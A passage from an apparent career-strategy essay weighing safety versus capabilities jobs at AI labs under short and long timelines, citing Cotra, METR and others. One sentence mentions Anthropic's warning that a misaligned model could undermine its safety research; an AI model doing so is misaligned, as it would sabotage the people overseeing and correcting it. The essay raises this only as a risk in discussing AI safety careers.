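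That is a good reason to want careful people in charge, but a weaker reason to join now. Few new employees decide how a company uses its AI agents, and someone who needs three years to reach that position will be too late on a two-year timeline. Someone who already has the leaders' trust, or who is joining at a senior level, has a much better case for joining. Even they can direct the agents only as far as the agents do what people intend, and Anthropic has warned that a misaligned model could undermine its safety research.

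Some of the decisions will come soon. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for dramatically faster progress. After reading METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Most of the people who will decide what Anthropic does next already work there.

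### Whether safety work begun now can pay off

Short timelines also reduce what a new safety researcher can achieve. Someone who needs six months to become useful loses a quarter of a two-year timeline, but only about 3% of a fifteen-year one. A new capabilities researcher loses the same share, so the delay alone doesn't favour either job. But much safety work helps only after other people act on it. Legislators have to accept a policy paper's recommendations, and a new safety method has to reach the labs before they build the models that need it.

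Jurkovic thinks that most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are following plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He would rather they press the labs or California's government for a pause or a sharp slowdown, and turn to the federal government if a much more serious incident occurs. Technical researchers outside the labs could investigate incidents and measure how fast AI is automating research. Lab staff could give those researchers access and time.

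METR's report is an example of safety work that produced results quickly. It took three months, and within days it had changed influential forecasts. But METR could do it only because it had spent years building a team and earning access to unreleased models, work that had to begin when its benefits looked distant.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline may allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. The second point is easy to forget in a month when everyone is shortening their timelines. People who abandon training, legislation and long research projects in 2026 will have made a mistake if Erdil's median is about right. Some engineering-heavy research can still wait, because future agents may do it in a fraction of the time.

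### Joining with two years left and with fifteen

If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a lasting 1% speed-up brings it about 1.8 months closer, but most of that time comes from years in which models are still far from the most dangerous ones. The benefit of helping a careful lab stay ahead is also much less certain. Fifteen years ago neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and today's leader may not be the company that builds superintelligence around 2041. There is also little reason to assume that Anthropic's leaders, staff and priorities will be the same by then. A capabilities job at Anthropic therefore looks less harmful than it would on a two-year timeline, but the argument for taking it also looks weaker. Work on laws, independent institutions or training new researchers has time to grow, and someone who wants to work at a lab can learn elsewhere first.

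If timelines are as short as two years, today's leading labs will probably build the crucial systems. Working on safety research, security or support for outside evaluators at those labs becomes more attractive for people who can be useful within months. Most long training programmes become harder to justify.

Capabilities work is the difficult case because a short timeline strengthens the arguments both for and against taking the job. The weeks lost to a faster race come from the most valuable part of the timeline. But Anthropic and OpenAI were only about a week apart in November, so a small speed-up could decide which of them wins the race. That matters a great deal to someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer and would use even a short lead well. Someone who doubts either point should be more reluctant to take the job if they expect a two-year timeline than if they expect a fifteen-year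 one.

Most people are unsure which view is right. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the two-year view, roughly Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion before 2029, and 80% to the fifteen-year view. If their work could do five times as much good in the short case, that case deserves slightly more weight in their plans (20 × 5 = 100, against 80). If it could do only three times as much, they should plan mainly for the longer one. The multiplier is a guess and differs between people. It is probably high for a security engineer who could start at a lab next month and low for a student four years from a doctorate.
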